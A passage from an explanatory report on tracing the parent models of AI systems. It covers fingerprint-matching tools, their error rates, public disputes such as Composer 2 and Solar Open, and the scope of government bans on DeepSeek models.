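A person then has to investigate the models on the list. Being on it means little, because the tool labels any score up to 0.65 "Not Matched" unless the architectures match. The size filter can also remove the true parent. If a developer pruned a 70-billion-weight model to 8 billion, a whole size band would separate the two, and the scan would never compare them. Users also have to download the weight fingerprints separately. Without them, the scan relies on configurations and tokenizers, which can't show descent.

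*modelDNA* describes a lighter scanner that takes about two minutes. It reads only samples from the weight files, which for a 7-billion-weight model means 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. It reports a match only if the estimated probability of one is at least 0.90, and labels anything from 0.50 up to 0.90 suggestive but unresolved. In a test on published models, it identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs.

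### Coverage, and what "no match" means

Cisco's catalogue covered about 150 base models at its launch in April 2026. Chang and colleagues report that by August it had grown to 184 models and VAIL's had 1,159. The *modelDNA* catalogue has 37. Even VAIL's catalogue covers only about one in 2,500 of the 2.9 million models on Hugging Face.

That ratio makes coverage look worse than it is, since a catalogue that includes a model doesn't also need every fine-tuned copy of it. The share of undeclared derivatives whose parent is in the catalogue would be a more useful figure, but none of the three projects reports it.

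A catalogue's coverage also limits how precise a match can be. If it includes Alibaba's models but not DeepSeek's distilled ones, a search for the parent of AceReason-Nemotron-7B can only lead to Alibaba. Chang and colleagues list that model under "Qwen", which is correct for the original source of its weights but doesn't help a buyer who wants to know whether DeepSeek was involved.

If a search finds nothing, there are three main explanations:

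- The developer really did train the model from scratch.
- The parent isn't in the catalogue. The card for Cisco's fingerprints on Hugging Face warns that new or rare architectures may match nothing until Cisco adds them.
- The developer changed the model too much for the method to recognise it. SOLAR-10.7B, for example, came from enlarging a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The *modelDNA* scanner returned "no match" because it can't yet align models of different depths.

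A low score can also mean that the comparison failed. The *modelDNA* scanner returns "insufficient" when it has too little evidence for a verdict, for instance because it can't unpack a compressed file. If a tool has no such result, the checker should find out which signals the tool was able to calculate before treating a low score as negative.

### The closest model may not be the parent

A ranking of candidate parents always has a top entry, even if the true parent is not among the candidates. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) ranked 33 candidates for each of five of DeepSeek's distilled models. Their method gives each model 250 fixed prompts and measures how much two models' lists of most likely next tokens overlap. The true base model ranked first for one of the five models and second for the other four.

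The top-scoring candidates were mostly close relatives. For the distilled Llama model, Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and the true base scored 0.29. For the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, the top candidate was Qwen3-0.6B, which a check of release dates would rule out as the parent because Alibaba released it months after DeepSeek's model.

When Wu and colleagues removed the true base from the catalogue, another model from the same developer came first in all five cases. When they also removed the other close relatives, the top candidate beat the runner-up by less than 1 per cent in four of the five cases. A narrow lead may therefore mean that the catalogue contains no close relative, but it can also mean that it contains several.

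The ranking can also reflect shared training data. Pythia models trained separately on identical data had an average overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.39 between fine-tuned models and their true bases. The method is therefore most useful for choosing which weights to compare next.

Repeating a search may not expose a wrong answer. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) examines searches for the base models of image generators. Heavily restyled versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a merge of them, came out closest to Stable Diffusion 2.1 in 359 of 360 sets of images. The paper also found that community fine-tunes became harder to tell apart as the catalogue of candidate models grew, whichever method it used. A larger catalogue is more likely to contain the true parent, but it also contains more models that resemble the parent.

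### The Nemotron and Qwen study

Chang and colleagues tested whether a model stays recognisably close to the family it came from after another company has trained it further and renamed it. They used NVIDIA's Nemotron models because NVIDIA documents whether each one started from Qwen, Llama or NVIDIA's own weights.

The study used two kinds of fingerprint. Cisco's came from the weights alone, without the architectural shortcut. VAIL's came from running the model on a fixed set of input tokens and recording its raw scores for possible next tokens. VAIL's method extracts a linear approximation of the model's calculation from these scores and finds the approximation's eigenvalues, which are the factors by which it stretches directions that it doesn't turn. The sizes of the eigenvalues form the fingerprint, and comparing two fingerprints gives a similarity from 0 to 1.

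VAIL has a separate fingerprint for monitoring hosted services. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes how it compares sampled answers from 800 short requests to detect changes over time.

For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the nearest neighbours in each catalogue, 15 in Cisco's and 100 in VAIL's, and counted the Qwen models among them. They divided the average share of Qwen models among the neighbours by Qwen's share of the whole catalogue, and called the result enrichment. For example, if 3 of the 15 neighbours in Cisco's catalogue are Qwen models on average, the share is 20 per cent. Qwen models make up 12 per cent of that catalogue, so the enrichment is 20 ÷ 12, or about 1.7. A value of 1 means Qwen models are equally common among the neighbours and in the whole catalogue.

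| Origin of the Nemotron weights | Cisco: models | Cisco: Qwen share | Cisco: enrichment | VAIL: models | VAIL: Qwen share | VAIL: enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22 | 20.9% | 1.74 (1.46–2.02) | 27 | 28.1% | 1.89 (1.53–2.24) |
| NVIDIA | 9 | 11.9% | 0.99 | 10 | 20.4% | 1.37 |
| Llama | 6 | 0.0% | 0.00 | 9 | 3.9% | 0.26 |
| All Nemotron models | 37 | 15.3% | 1.27 (0.99–1.56) | 46 | 21.7% | 1.46 (1.15–1.76) |

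The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals, which the researchers calculated by resampling the Nemotron models 10,000 times. For the models with Qwen weights, both intervals are well above 1. For all the Nemotron models together, Cisco's interval just includes 1, so that result is weaker.

Both methods also put the three groups in the expected order. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers took pairs of models from different groups and counted how often the model expected to have more Qwen neighbours did. The count was 347 out of 384 for Cisco and 480 out of 603 for VAIL. Chance would give about half. They then shuffled the group labels 100,000 times. The p-values, 0.00001 for Cisco and 0.00002 for VAIL, imply that no shuffle matched Cisco's count and only one matched VAIL's.

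Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented Qwen weights, didn't show the same pattern. Qwen's enrichment among the neighbours of Google's models was 0.81 in Cisco's catalogue and 1.00 in VAIL's. For Meta's models, it was 0.30 and 0.15. So the number of Qwen models in the catalogues doesn't by itself explain the Nemotron result.

The group with NVIDIA's own weights is harder to interpret. Its Qwen share was average by Cisco's measure but above average by VAIL's. Training on text from Qwen models could make NVIDIA's models behave more like Qwen without making their weights more similar. Chang and colleagues suggest this explanation but can't rule out chance or differences between the catalogues.

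The paper also acknowledges several limits. The catalogues are hand-picked, so a different selection would change the enrichment figures. Some Nemotron models are variants from a single series, which probably makes the intervals too narrow. The groups depend on public documentation, and the lack of a documented link doesn't prove that Google's and Meta's models are independent of Qwen.

The averages are also a poor guide to any single model. In Cisco's catalogue, the number of Qwen models among a model's 15 neighbours ranged from one to five (7 to 33 per cent), both for models with Qwen weights and for those with NVIDIA's own. In VAIL's, at least one model with Qwen weights had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours. Family averages can hide real links too. Several Nemotron models have Llama weights, yet NVIDIA's models were slightly under-represented among the neighbours of Meta's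 models in both catalogues.

The study is good evidence that traces of ancestry survive further training and renaming. It doesn't measure how reliably a search would find an undeclared parent, because the researchers already knew the documented ancestry and tested groups of models.

### How many flags would be false

Cisco's benchmark of 111 pairs, which produced four errors, gives a starting point for estimating that. Help Net Security lists a precision of 98.1 per cent and a recall of 94.6 per cent, and only one division of the errors fits those figures: three missed links among the 55 related pairs and one false alarm among the 56 unrelated ones. (This gives a recall of 94.5 per cent, so the published figure is slightly off.) Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes to a model. Such changes can explain a missed link, but not why two unrelated models matched.

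The benchmark had about equal numbers of related and unrelated pairs. In a real collection, undeclared derivatives may be much rarer. Suppose a company checks 1,000 models, of which 5 per cent are undeclared derivatives, and the tool makes errors at the benchmark rates:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 undeclared derivatives | 47 | 3 |
| 950 unrelated models | 17 | 933 |

About a quarter of the 64 flags would be false, although the tool's precision on the benchmark was 98.1 per cent. If only 1 per cent of the models were undeclared derivatives, about two-thirds of the flags would be false.

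Even this is optimistic, because it allows only one comparison per model. A search makes many. If each comparison with an unrelated reference had a 1 in 56 chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 150 comparisons would be

1 − (55/56)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.93.

At that rate, almost every original model would match something, but the real figure is probably much lower. False alarms cluster on a few models, because a model that happens to resemble one Llama model will tend to resemble others. The size filter also removes many comparisons. Finally, Cisco chose difficult unrelated pairs for the benchmark, such as models with the same tokenizer, and most pairs in a catalogue should be easier to tell apart.

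One false alarm in 56 pairs is also too little evidence to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 9.6 per cent. If each of the 950 unrelated models in the example were compared only once, that range would mean anywhere from zero or one false flag to about 90. Similarly, *modelDNA* had no false alarms in 107 pairs, which is compatible with a rate of up to 2.8 per cent. At that rate, 37 independent comparisons would have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

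To keep the chance of a false match below 5 per cent in a search of 150 references, the rate per comparison would have to be about 1 in 2,900. Showing such a rate with 95 per cent confidence would take roughly 8,800 independent pairs of unrelated models without an error. Cisco could gather much of this evidence by comparing its references with one another, since 150 models make 11,175 pairs, most of them from different families. These pairs wouldn't be fully independent, but they would be far more informative than 56 pairs. The *modelDNA* scanner already prints the typical scores of unrelated models in its catalogue next to each result, so users can see how unusual a score is.

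Parents missing from the catalogue also make an unflagged result less reliable, and a more accurate comparison wouldn't fix this. In the example with 1,000 models, an unflagged model has about a 0.3 per cent chance of being an undeclared derivative. If the catalogue contained the parents of only 60 per cent of the derivatives, the tool would find 28 of the 50, and that chance would rise to 2.3 per cent.

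### What counts as proof

Cisco doesn't treat a match from its own tool as proof of descent. Under the evidence standard in its Constitution, Cisco accepts three kinds of evidence for a link:

- official documentation in which the releasing organisation names the parent and the method of derivation;
- verification of the checkpoints, by matching hashes, comparing layers or rerunning the scripts that produced the model;
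- an authoritative analysis by a third party, either peer-reviewed or widely cited.

A similar name or architecture isn't enough to verify that one model descends from another, and Chang and colleagues add that statistical similarity between weights isn't enough by itself either. This makes it unclear what counts as verification, because comparing two checkpoints layer by layer also produces a statistical similarity. A sensible reading is that a detailed comparison with a known error rate, such as Zhu and colleagues' independence test, can count, while a summary score from a catalogue search can't.

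If the evidence remains ambiguous, Cisco labels the models independent. The *modelDNA* scanner's verdicts are similarly cautious, and the strongest is only that the weights are "statistically consistent" with descent from a particular model.

This caution suits a licence dispute better than a security review. Cisco relies on later audits to catch missed links, but a buyer deciding whether to install a model may be the last person to check it. A missed link could mean running a model with an inherited backdoor, while a reviewer may need only a few days to rule out a false alarm.

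Suppose, for illustration, that a review costs $2,000 and an undetected link would cost $200,000. A review that reliably found such links would be worthwhile whenever the chance of one exceeded 1 per cent. In the example above, that would include every flagged model, and also the unflagged ones if the catalogue lacked 40 per cent of the parents. The buyer should therefore use a low threshold for asking questions and a much higher one for accusing anyone.

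### What to do after a flag

The first follow-up is to compare the two models' weights directly, using a different method from the one that found the match. The checker should include the candidate's close relatives, since the search may have found a sibling of the true parent. If the match rested mainly on architecture or tokenizer, the weight comparison will often be enough to dismiss it.

If the match holds up, the buyer should ask the supplier about it. Cisco suggests asking for the base checkpoints, the methods of derivation, the main datasets, any distillation teachers and reward models, the licences, and who has access after release. The buyer should also name the suspected ancestor and ask whether training started from that checkpoint or from anything derived from it, since a specific question is harder to answer vaguely.

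A supplier who says the model is original should have training records that support the claim. A language model with random weights gives every token roughly equal probability, so with a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens its average loss starts near ln(152,064), or about 11.9. A fine-tuned model normally starts far lower. Saved checkpoints are better evidence than logs, which are easy to edit. The earliest checkpoints should resemble the candidate most closely if the model descends from it, while the first checkpoint should show no resemblance if the supplier trained the model from scratch.

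Some suppliers will not have kept early checkpoints, and others will refuse to share them. Neither proves that the supplier copied a model. The buyer can still decline the purchase, or ask for a contractual warranty that names the suspected parent.

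## How undisclosed origins have come to light

The best-known disputes over a model's origin began with outsiders who had no power to demand training records. Some noticed a name in a file or a network request. Others compared a few tensors and published a similarity score, and one of those scores led to a false accusation.

### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor is a programming tool in which AI models write and edit code. In March 2026 the company behind it launched its own model, Composer 2, without mentioning that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reports that a developer called Fynn found out within hours. Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that records what passes between an application and the internet, and read the model's ID in an outgoing request.

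The ID that refers to Kimi was not conclusive, because it could have been an old label. Moonshot soon confirmed that Kimi K2.5 was the foundation, in a statement of 20 March that Willison (2026) reproduces. It added that Cursor had access through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

Cursor also confirmed the link, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), and admitted that it should have mentioned Kimi at launch. Its vice-president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base. If so, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot, far above the one-third threshold at which the European Commission's guidelines treat a modifier as a provider. Composer 2 is still a direct descendant of Kimi under Cisco's definition, which includes any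 training that starts from another model's checkpoint.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which Cursor published later that month, names the base as Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights with 32 billion active. Cursor chose it for its coding knowledge, its ability to keep track of a program's state, how well it predicted Cursor's own code, and how efficiently it ran. Cursor then put it through continued pretraining, mostly on code, and reinforcement learning that updated all the weights. It also added new layers, trained from scratch, that speed up text generation. Someone with the model's files would therefore find some new tensors among the inherited ones, but Fynn had only network traffic to work with.

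Cursor has been open about the base model since then. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush thanks the Kimi team, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes the next version, Composer 2.5, as also based on Kimi K2.5. The company still faces political criticism for the choice, including in a November 2026 congressional report covered in Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

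### Rakuten AI 3.0 and DeepSeek-V3

The Japanese internet company Rakuten also left a name in a published file. Its model card for Rakuten AI 3.0, released in 2026, credits the open-source community in general terms. The card lists 671 billion weights, 37 billion active, the same counts as DeepSeek-V3. Coinlive reports that Rakuten did not disclose which model it had started from, and that a Japanese government programme had supplied some of the computing power.

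According to the technology blog KOCPC, developers opened the configuration file less than a day after the release. Its "model_type" field contained "deepseek_v3", its architecture field contained "DeepseekV3ForCausalLM", and the width was 7,168, the same as in DeepSeek's model.

Those fields are good evidence that Rakuten's model has DeepSeek-V3's architecture, but they can't show whether it was built from DeepSeek's weights. Descent from a DeepSeek checkpoint is still by far the most likely explanation, because training that architecture from random weights would have been very expensive and Rakuten's model card describes building on open-source work. Rakuten published the weights, so anyone could test this by comparing a few corresponding tensors from the two models, without downloading either in full.

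### Yi and Llama

In November 2023 the Chinese start-up 01.AI released Yi-34B. A developer named Hartford (ehartford on Hugging Face) pointed out that it had the architecture of Meta's Llama with some tensors renamed. TechNode (2023) reported that two were renamed. The new names stopped software written for Llama from loading the model, and Hartford asked 01.AI to change them.

01.AI agreed in the same discussion, and the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model* reports that the company called the naming an oversight. Hartford saw nothing odd in the shared design and noted that models with the same architecture can have completely different training data. The research group EleutherAI later made the same point in response to press coverage that had treated Yi as dependent on Meta. Llama's building blocks were already public, and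 using them did not give 01.AI any of Meta's weights. The complaint was about compatibility and credit, and the renamed tensors were not evidence that 01.AI had copied Llama's weights.

### Huawei's Pangu and Qwen

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on 30 June 2025. On 4 July an entity calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging an "extraordinary correlation" between that model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, as Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reports. According to Zhang (2025), the paper gave a correlation of 0.927 between the distributions of the two models' attention weights. It also cited a line in Huawei's code that attributed the copyright to "The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

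Huawei's research lab replied the next day that it had trained Pangu from scratch on its own Ascend chips, not by further training another company's model, The Decoder reports. The lab also said it had used other open-source code in line with the usual rules, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. HonestAGI's paper later disappeared from GitHub, but an archived copy survives.

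Huawei's explanation is enough to explain the copyright line, which is evidence of shared code, not shared weights. The correlation is harder to dismiss, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because it compares how the attention weights are distributed, not whether individual weights correspond. Such summaries can be similar in unrelated models, as some of GhostSpec's scores were. A score of 0.927 is convincing only if a large set of unrelated pairs rarely comes close to it.

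The difference in size doesn't rule out that Huawei built its model from Qwen either. Pangu Pro MoE has 72 billion weights and the Qwen model 14 billion, but developers can expand ordinary models by adding experts, and Zeng and colleagues' weight comparison can recognise the result. Both models' weights are public, so outsiders can make that comparison. It would be much better evidence than HonestAGI's figure, and better than Huawei's denial, which outsiders can't check without the training logs and early checkpoints.

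### The false alarm over Solar Open

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT is running a contest to develop "sovereign" AI models and provides computing power to the teams that remain in it. Digital Today reports that the contest rules require a domestic model designed and pretrained by the team, and exclude models made by fine-tuning a foreign one. A company could therefore lose its place if its model were found to derive from a foreign model it hadn't disclosed.

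On 1 January 2026, two weeks before the first results, Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, accused one of the five teams, Upstage, of breaking this rule. Ko claimed that Upstage had derived Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that the main evidence was a 96.8 per cent similarity between some of the models' normalisation weights.

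Those weights are scaling factors, one for each position across the model's width. They normally start at 1, and most stay positive throughout training. Any two lists of positive numbers of similar size point in roughly the same direction, so their cosine is high even if their variations are unrelated. For example, the lists (0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.0) and (1.0, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2) have a cosine of 4.00/4.08, or 0.98. Subtracting each list's average, 1, leaves (−0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) and (0, −0.2, 0, 0.2), whose cosine is 0. The cosine after this subtraction is the Pearson correlation.

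For long unrelated lists whose standard deviation is a fraction *c* of their average, the expected cosine is about

1 / (1 + *c*²).

If *c* is 0.18, this comes to 0.969. A modest spread is therefore enough to produce Ko's figure without any common ancestry.

The accuser's company, Sionic AI, later published the missing comparison. *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* added INTELLECT-3, which descends from GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, an unrelated model of the same width.

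| Pair | Relationship | Cosine | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | Parent and fine-tuned copy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar Open and Phi-3.5-MoE | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-3.5-MoE | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The third row undermines the accusation, since Solar Open was closer by cosine to Microsoft's model than to GLM, the model Ko said it came from. A second control compares only Solar Open and GLM. If Solar Open descended from GLM, each of its layers should match the same-numbered layer in GLM much better than it matches GLM's other layers. But the average cosine was 0.950 for same-numbered layers and 0.940 for the rest.

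The INTELLECT-3 row tests whether the new measure can recognise a true descendant. The model's perfect score might have arisen only because its developer left the normalisation weights unchanged during fine-tuning. Sionic AI ruled this out by showing that more than 90 per cent of these weights had changed in each of the first three layers, though only very slightly.

A correlation near zero doesn't prove that two models are independent, because someone who copied a model and reordered its units would also reorder its normalisation weights. Sionic AI concludes that these weights alone can't decide the question. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit uses the cosine between normalisation weights as one of its five signals. Unrelated models will tend to score high on this signal unless the tool subtracts the averages first, though the other four signals limit the effect on the overall result.

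### What Upstage showed

On 2 January, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, while some 2,000 more watched online, according to Digital Today. KoreaTechDesk reports that the records included loss curves that started high and fell gradually, as expected of a model trained from scratch. Scores on a general-knowledge test rose over the same period.

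Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. Kim said that the disputed weights made up only 0.0004 per cent of the model, and that the remaining 99.9996 per cent was therefore completely different. The first figure is about right, since two lists of 4,096 weights in each of 48 layers come to 393,216 out of 100 billion. But Ko had compared only those weights, so the figure is not evidence that the rest were different. Kim also said that the two tokenizers had about 80,000 entries in common, or 41 per cent of Solar Open's 196,000. The overlap is 53 per cent of GLM's smaller vocabulary of about 150,000, but neither percentage is evidence about the weights.

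Ko apologised on 3 January for publishing the claim before cross-checking it. Upstage corrected a smaller fault of its own by updating its licence notice to properly credit some open-source code it had reused for running the model.

### Naver and the meaning of "from scratch"

Within days, a second team, Naver Cloud, came under suspicion. Developers compared the vision encoder in its entry, the part that turns images into numbers a language model can use, with the one in Alibaba's Qwen models. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 99.51 per cent and a Pearson correlation of at least 98.98 per cent. The Pearson correlation is calculated after subtracting the averages, which made almost no difference here, unlike in Upstage's case.

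Naver admitted using Qwen's encoder. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve and said that the model's "brain", which handles language and reasoning, was entirely its own. Accounts differ on whether Naver had changed the encoder. Lee describes Naver's version as fine-tuned, but according to the ministry, Naver wrote in its technical report that it had used the weights unchanged. An unaltered copy should match its source perfectly, so either Naver had trained the encoder slightly or the developers had compared it with a different Qwen release.

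The ministry announced its decision on 15 January. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) sets out the three parts of its test for originality:

- technical: the team must train the model from start to finish with an architecture, data and training process it developed itself, though it may use open-source tools;
- policy: no outside licence may limit control of the model;
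- ethical: the team must be open about its methods and follow open-source licences.

The minimum technical requirement was that training start from newly initialised weights. Ten outside specialists reviewed the teams' technical reports and training logs. Naver Cloud was eliminated because its encoder did not meet the requirement, and NC AI, the AI subsidiary of the game company NCSoft, was eliminated because of its scores. Asia Business Daily reports that only NC AI would have been eliminated on scores alone. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced.

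The ministry said in a briefing, translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), that using an outside encoder is common in development. It objected that Naver had frozen the encoder's weights instead of training them further. Experts had criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom credited other work, but the ministry treated this as an ethical shortcoming, not a reason to fail them. Naver also argued that the encoder was a small part of its model and that the company had its own encoder. It gave this explanation after the evaluation had closed, and the ministry did not consider it.

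This standard does not measure how much work a developer did. Composer 2 would fail it, although Cursor says it supplied three-quarters of the computing power. A model with Llama's architecture could meet the requirement for new weights, though the ministry might still object to the borrowed design. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that the contest should put less emphasis on training from scratch and more on whether a team has the right to modify and run its model independently. That is a reasonable objection for a government worried about losing access to foreign AI, because a frozen encoder under a permissive licence would keep working even if Alibaba stopped releasing models.

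The ministry promised more specific criteria, with scores based on how much of the training a team does itself. Naver accepted the decision and did not try to re-enter. In September, a group led by Naver won a separate government project to build a cybersecurity model, as The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) reports. The three teams that had advanced in January also passed the second round in August, according to Asia Business Daily (2026).

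### Comparing the disputes

| Model | What prompted the dispute | What supports the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Model ID in network traffic | Both companies confirmed the Kimi base |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | Names in the configuration file | DeepSeek's architecture; descent likely but not shown by the file |
| Yi-34B | Llama's design with renamed tensors | 01.AI agreed to restore the names; no evidence of copied weights |
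| Pangu Pro MoE | Correlation of attention weights, plus a copyright line | Huawei's denial; unresolved |
| Solar Open 100B | Cosine of normalisation weights | Upstage's training records; accusation withdrawn |
| Naver's model | Comparison of encoder weights | Naver's admission and technical report |

Names and other details in files or traffic prompted three of the six disputes, and statistical comparisons prompted the other three. Of those comparisons, one was right, one was wrong and one remains unresolved. Only the Solar Open dispute depended on the developer's private training records. The disputes over Composer 2 and Naver's model did not require those records because the developers confirmed what outsiders had found.

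The leaked names were quick to find and easy for anyone to verify, but they were also the easiest evidence to remove. Cursor could have given its model another ID, and Rakuten could have renamed the architecture in its configuration and supplied its own loading code. Searching for such names is therefore worth an hour of a checker's time, but finding none is almost no evidence that a model was developed independently.

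These six disputes can't show how common undisclosed parent models are, because a parent that stays hidden never causes a dispute. If three companies leave a parent's name in a file, the public record contains three cases, whether three other companies removed the name or three hundred did. For the same reason, the even split between cases found through leaks and cases found through statistics doesn't show which method detects more.

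The sample is also skewed towards prominent companies and models with published weights, which were involved in five of the six cases. Upstage could fill a room and draw a livestream audience within a day of the accusation because a national contest depended on the answer. A small developer facing the same mistaken score might have no saved checkpoints to show, and might not attract an audience if it did.

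## What the DeepSeek bans cover

Cursor faced some embarrassment for leaving Kimi out of its launch announcement. A supplier that doesn't disclose that it uses DeepSeek can cause its customers legal trouble, because several governments have banned DeepSeek from their systems. The bans vary in scope. Most of the early ones restrict the company's chatbot app and online service. The US defence act restricts any AI that DeepSeek developed, whoever runs it. An order from the US Department of Homeland Security also covers products that other companies developed with DeepSeek's technology.

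### Data protection orders and government devices

DeepSeek's free app became popular around the world in January 2025, and most of the app bans followed within weeks.

| Place | Date | What the rule restricts | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | Processing of Italian users' personal data | DeepSeek |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | DeepSeek's AI service | Government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure |
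| Australia | 4 February 2025 | DeepSeek's "products, applications and web services" | Federal government bodies |
| South Korea | February 2025 | DeepSeek on government computers | Government bodies |
| Virginia | 11 February 2025 | DeepSeek on state devices and networks | State employees, contractors and anyone using the state's networks |
| Czech Republic | 9 July 2025 | DeepSeek's products, apps, websites and programming interface | Public administration |

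Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, why, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority found this insufficient and ordered the company to limit its processing of Italian users' data immediately. The order binds only DeepSeek. It doesn't affect an Italian company that runs a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1 on its own servers, because that company sends DeepSeek no data.

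South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers because of the company's data collection and the risk of leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). DeepSeek also suspended new downloads of its app there after the country's privacy regulator objected. It resumed them in April 2025 after revising its privacy policy, without having to change the model.

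The wording for government devices is often looser. Australia's phrase "web services" can't include a file that an agency has downloaded, but "products" might. Of all these rules, the Czech cybersecurity agency's most clearly separates the service from the weights, because it exempts open-source DeepSeek models that run locally without any contact with the company's servers.

In the United States, state governors acted before Congress did. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* describes a ban covering devices that the state owns or leases and networks that it owns or maintains. An analysis on LexBlog divides the ban into three parts:

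- agency employees and contract employees may not download or use DeepSeek's AI on state-issued devices;
- people and companies with state contracts may not do so on equipment that the state owns or leases;
- nobody may do so over the state's wireless networks.

The last of these applies even to a visitor with a private phone. The executive branch also led the response in Texas and New York, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would also cover other Chinese models. The phrase "derivative tools" in Tennessee's assessment of DeepSeek could include another company's product built on a DeepSeek model. Few of the other state rules go that far, since state officials were mainly worried about an app on an employee's phone.

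### Section 1532 of the US defence act

Congress took a different approach in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual US defence law, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. Section 1532 gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. The full text is in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws. It defines covered AI in two parts:

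- "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek";
- any AI or successor AI developed by High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, by an entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or by one in which it directly or indirectly owns at least 20 per cent.

The ban depends on who developed the AI, so it covers an offline copy of R1 on a Pentagon server even though that copy can't send anything to China. The same copy would be exempt under the Czech rule.

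The 20 per cent threshold limits the ban less than it appears to, because Congress set no minimum for funding or support. A small grant from High Flyer could bring another laboratory's models under the ban. Congress also did not define "supported" or "successor". On the most natural reading, DeepSeek or a High Flyer entity must have developed the successor itself. The term therefore covers DeepSeek's later releases but does not clearly cover a model that someone else made from them.

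Contractors had the same 30 days to comply. They may not use covered AI "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the department. A software company could break the rule by using DeepSeek to write code for the Pentagon, but not by using it for an unrelated commercial customer, if it keeps the two jobs separate.

The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research, for testing and analysis needed for national security, for counterterrorism and similar operations, or for mission-critical functions. Anyone who wants to use a Pentagon system to examine a DeepSeek model for backdoors would presumably need a waiver.

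### What the act does about other Chinese models

Some official summaries make section 1532 sound much broader than it is. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress on legislation, describes the section in *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) as a prohibition on AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer "or systems from covered nations". The covered nations are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so that wording would also ban Alibaba's Qwen models. The summary that AGORA prints above the law also combines the two categories.

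The text treats them separately. For AI from other companies, the Secretary "shall consider issuing" guidance to exclude it, if the Secretary determines that it poses a risk to national security. This applies to companies that produce or provide AI models or applications and that meet at least one of three conditions:

- the company is on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several US trade blacklists, or on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military;
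- it is domiciled in a covered nation;
- it is under foreign ownership, control or influence by a covered nation, and nothing has adequately reduced the risk.

Alibaba meets the second condition. The Chinese developer Zhipu meets the first as well, since House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that it is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, one of the blacklists in question. Contractors must stop using such a company's AI for Pentagon work only if the Secretary issues guidance covering it. Someone checking one of Alibaba's Qwen models for a defence contract therefore has to look for that guidance, but doesn't need to for a DeepSeek model because the statute already bans it.

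SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* reports on a separate bill, introduced in 2025, that would keep Chinese AI out of all federal agencies, with exceptions for uses such as research and counterterrorism. That bill is closer to a flat ban on Chinese AI than section 1532 is.

### The intelligence agencies

Section 6604 of the same act, which applies to intelligence agencies, is narrower. It covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", according to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. Congress gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to develop standards requiring the software's removal from national security systems, including those that contractors run for the agencies. The standards must include exceptions for research and national security purposes,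 with safeguards for each.

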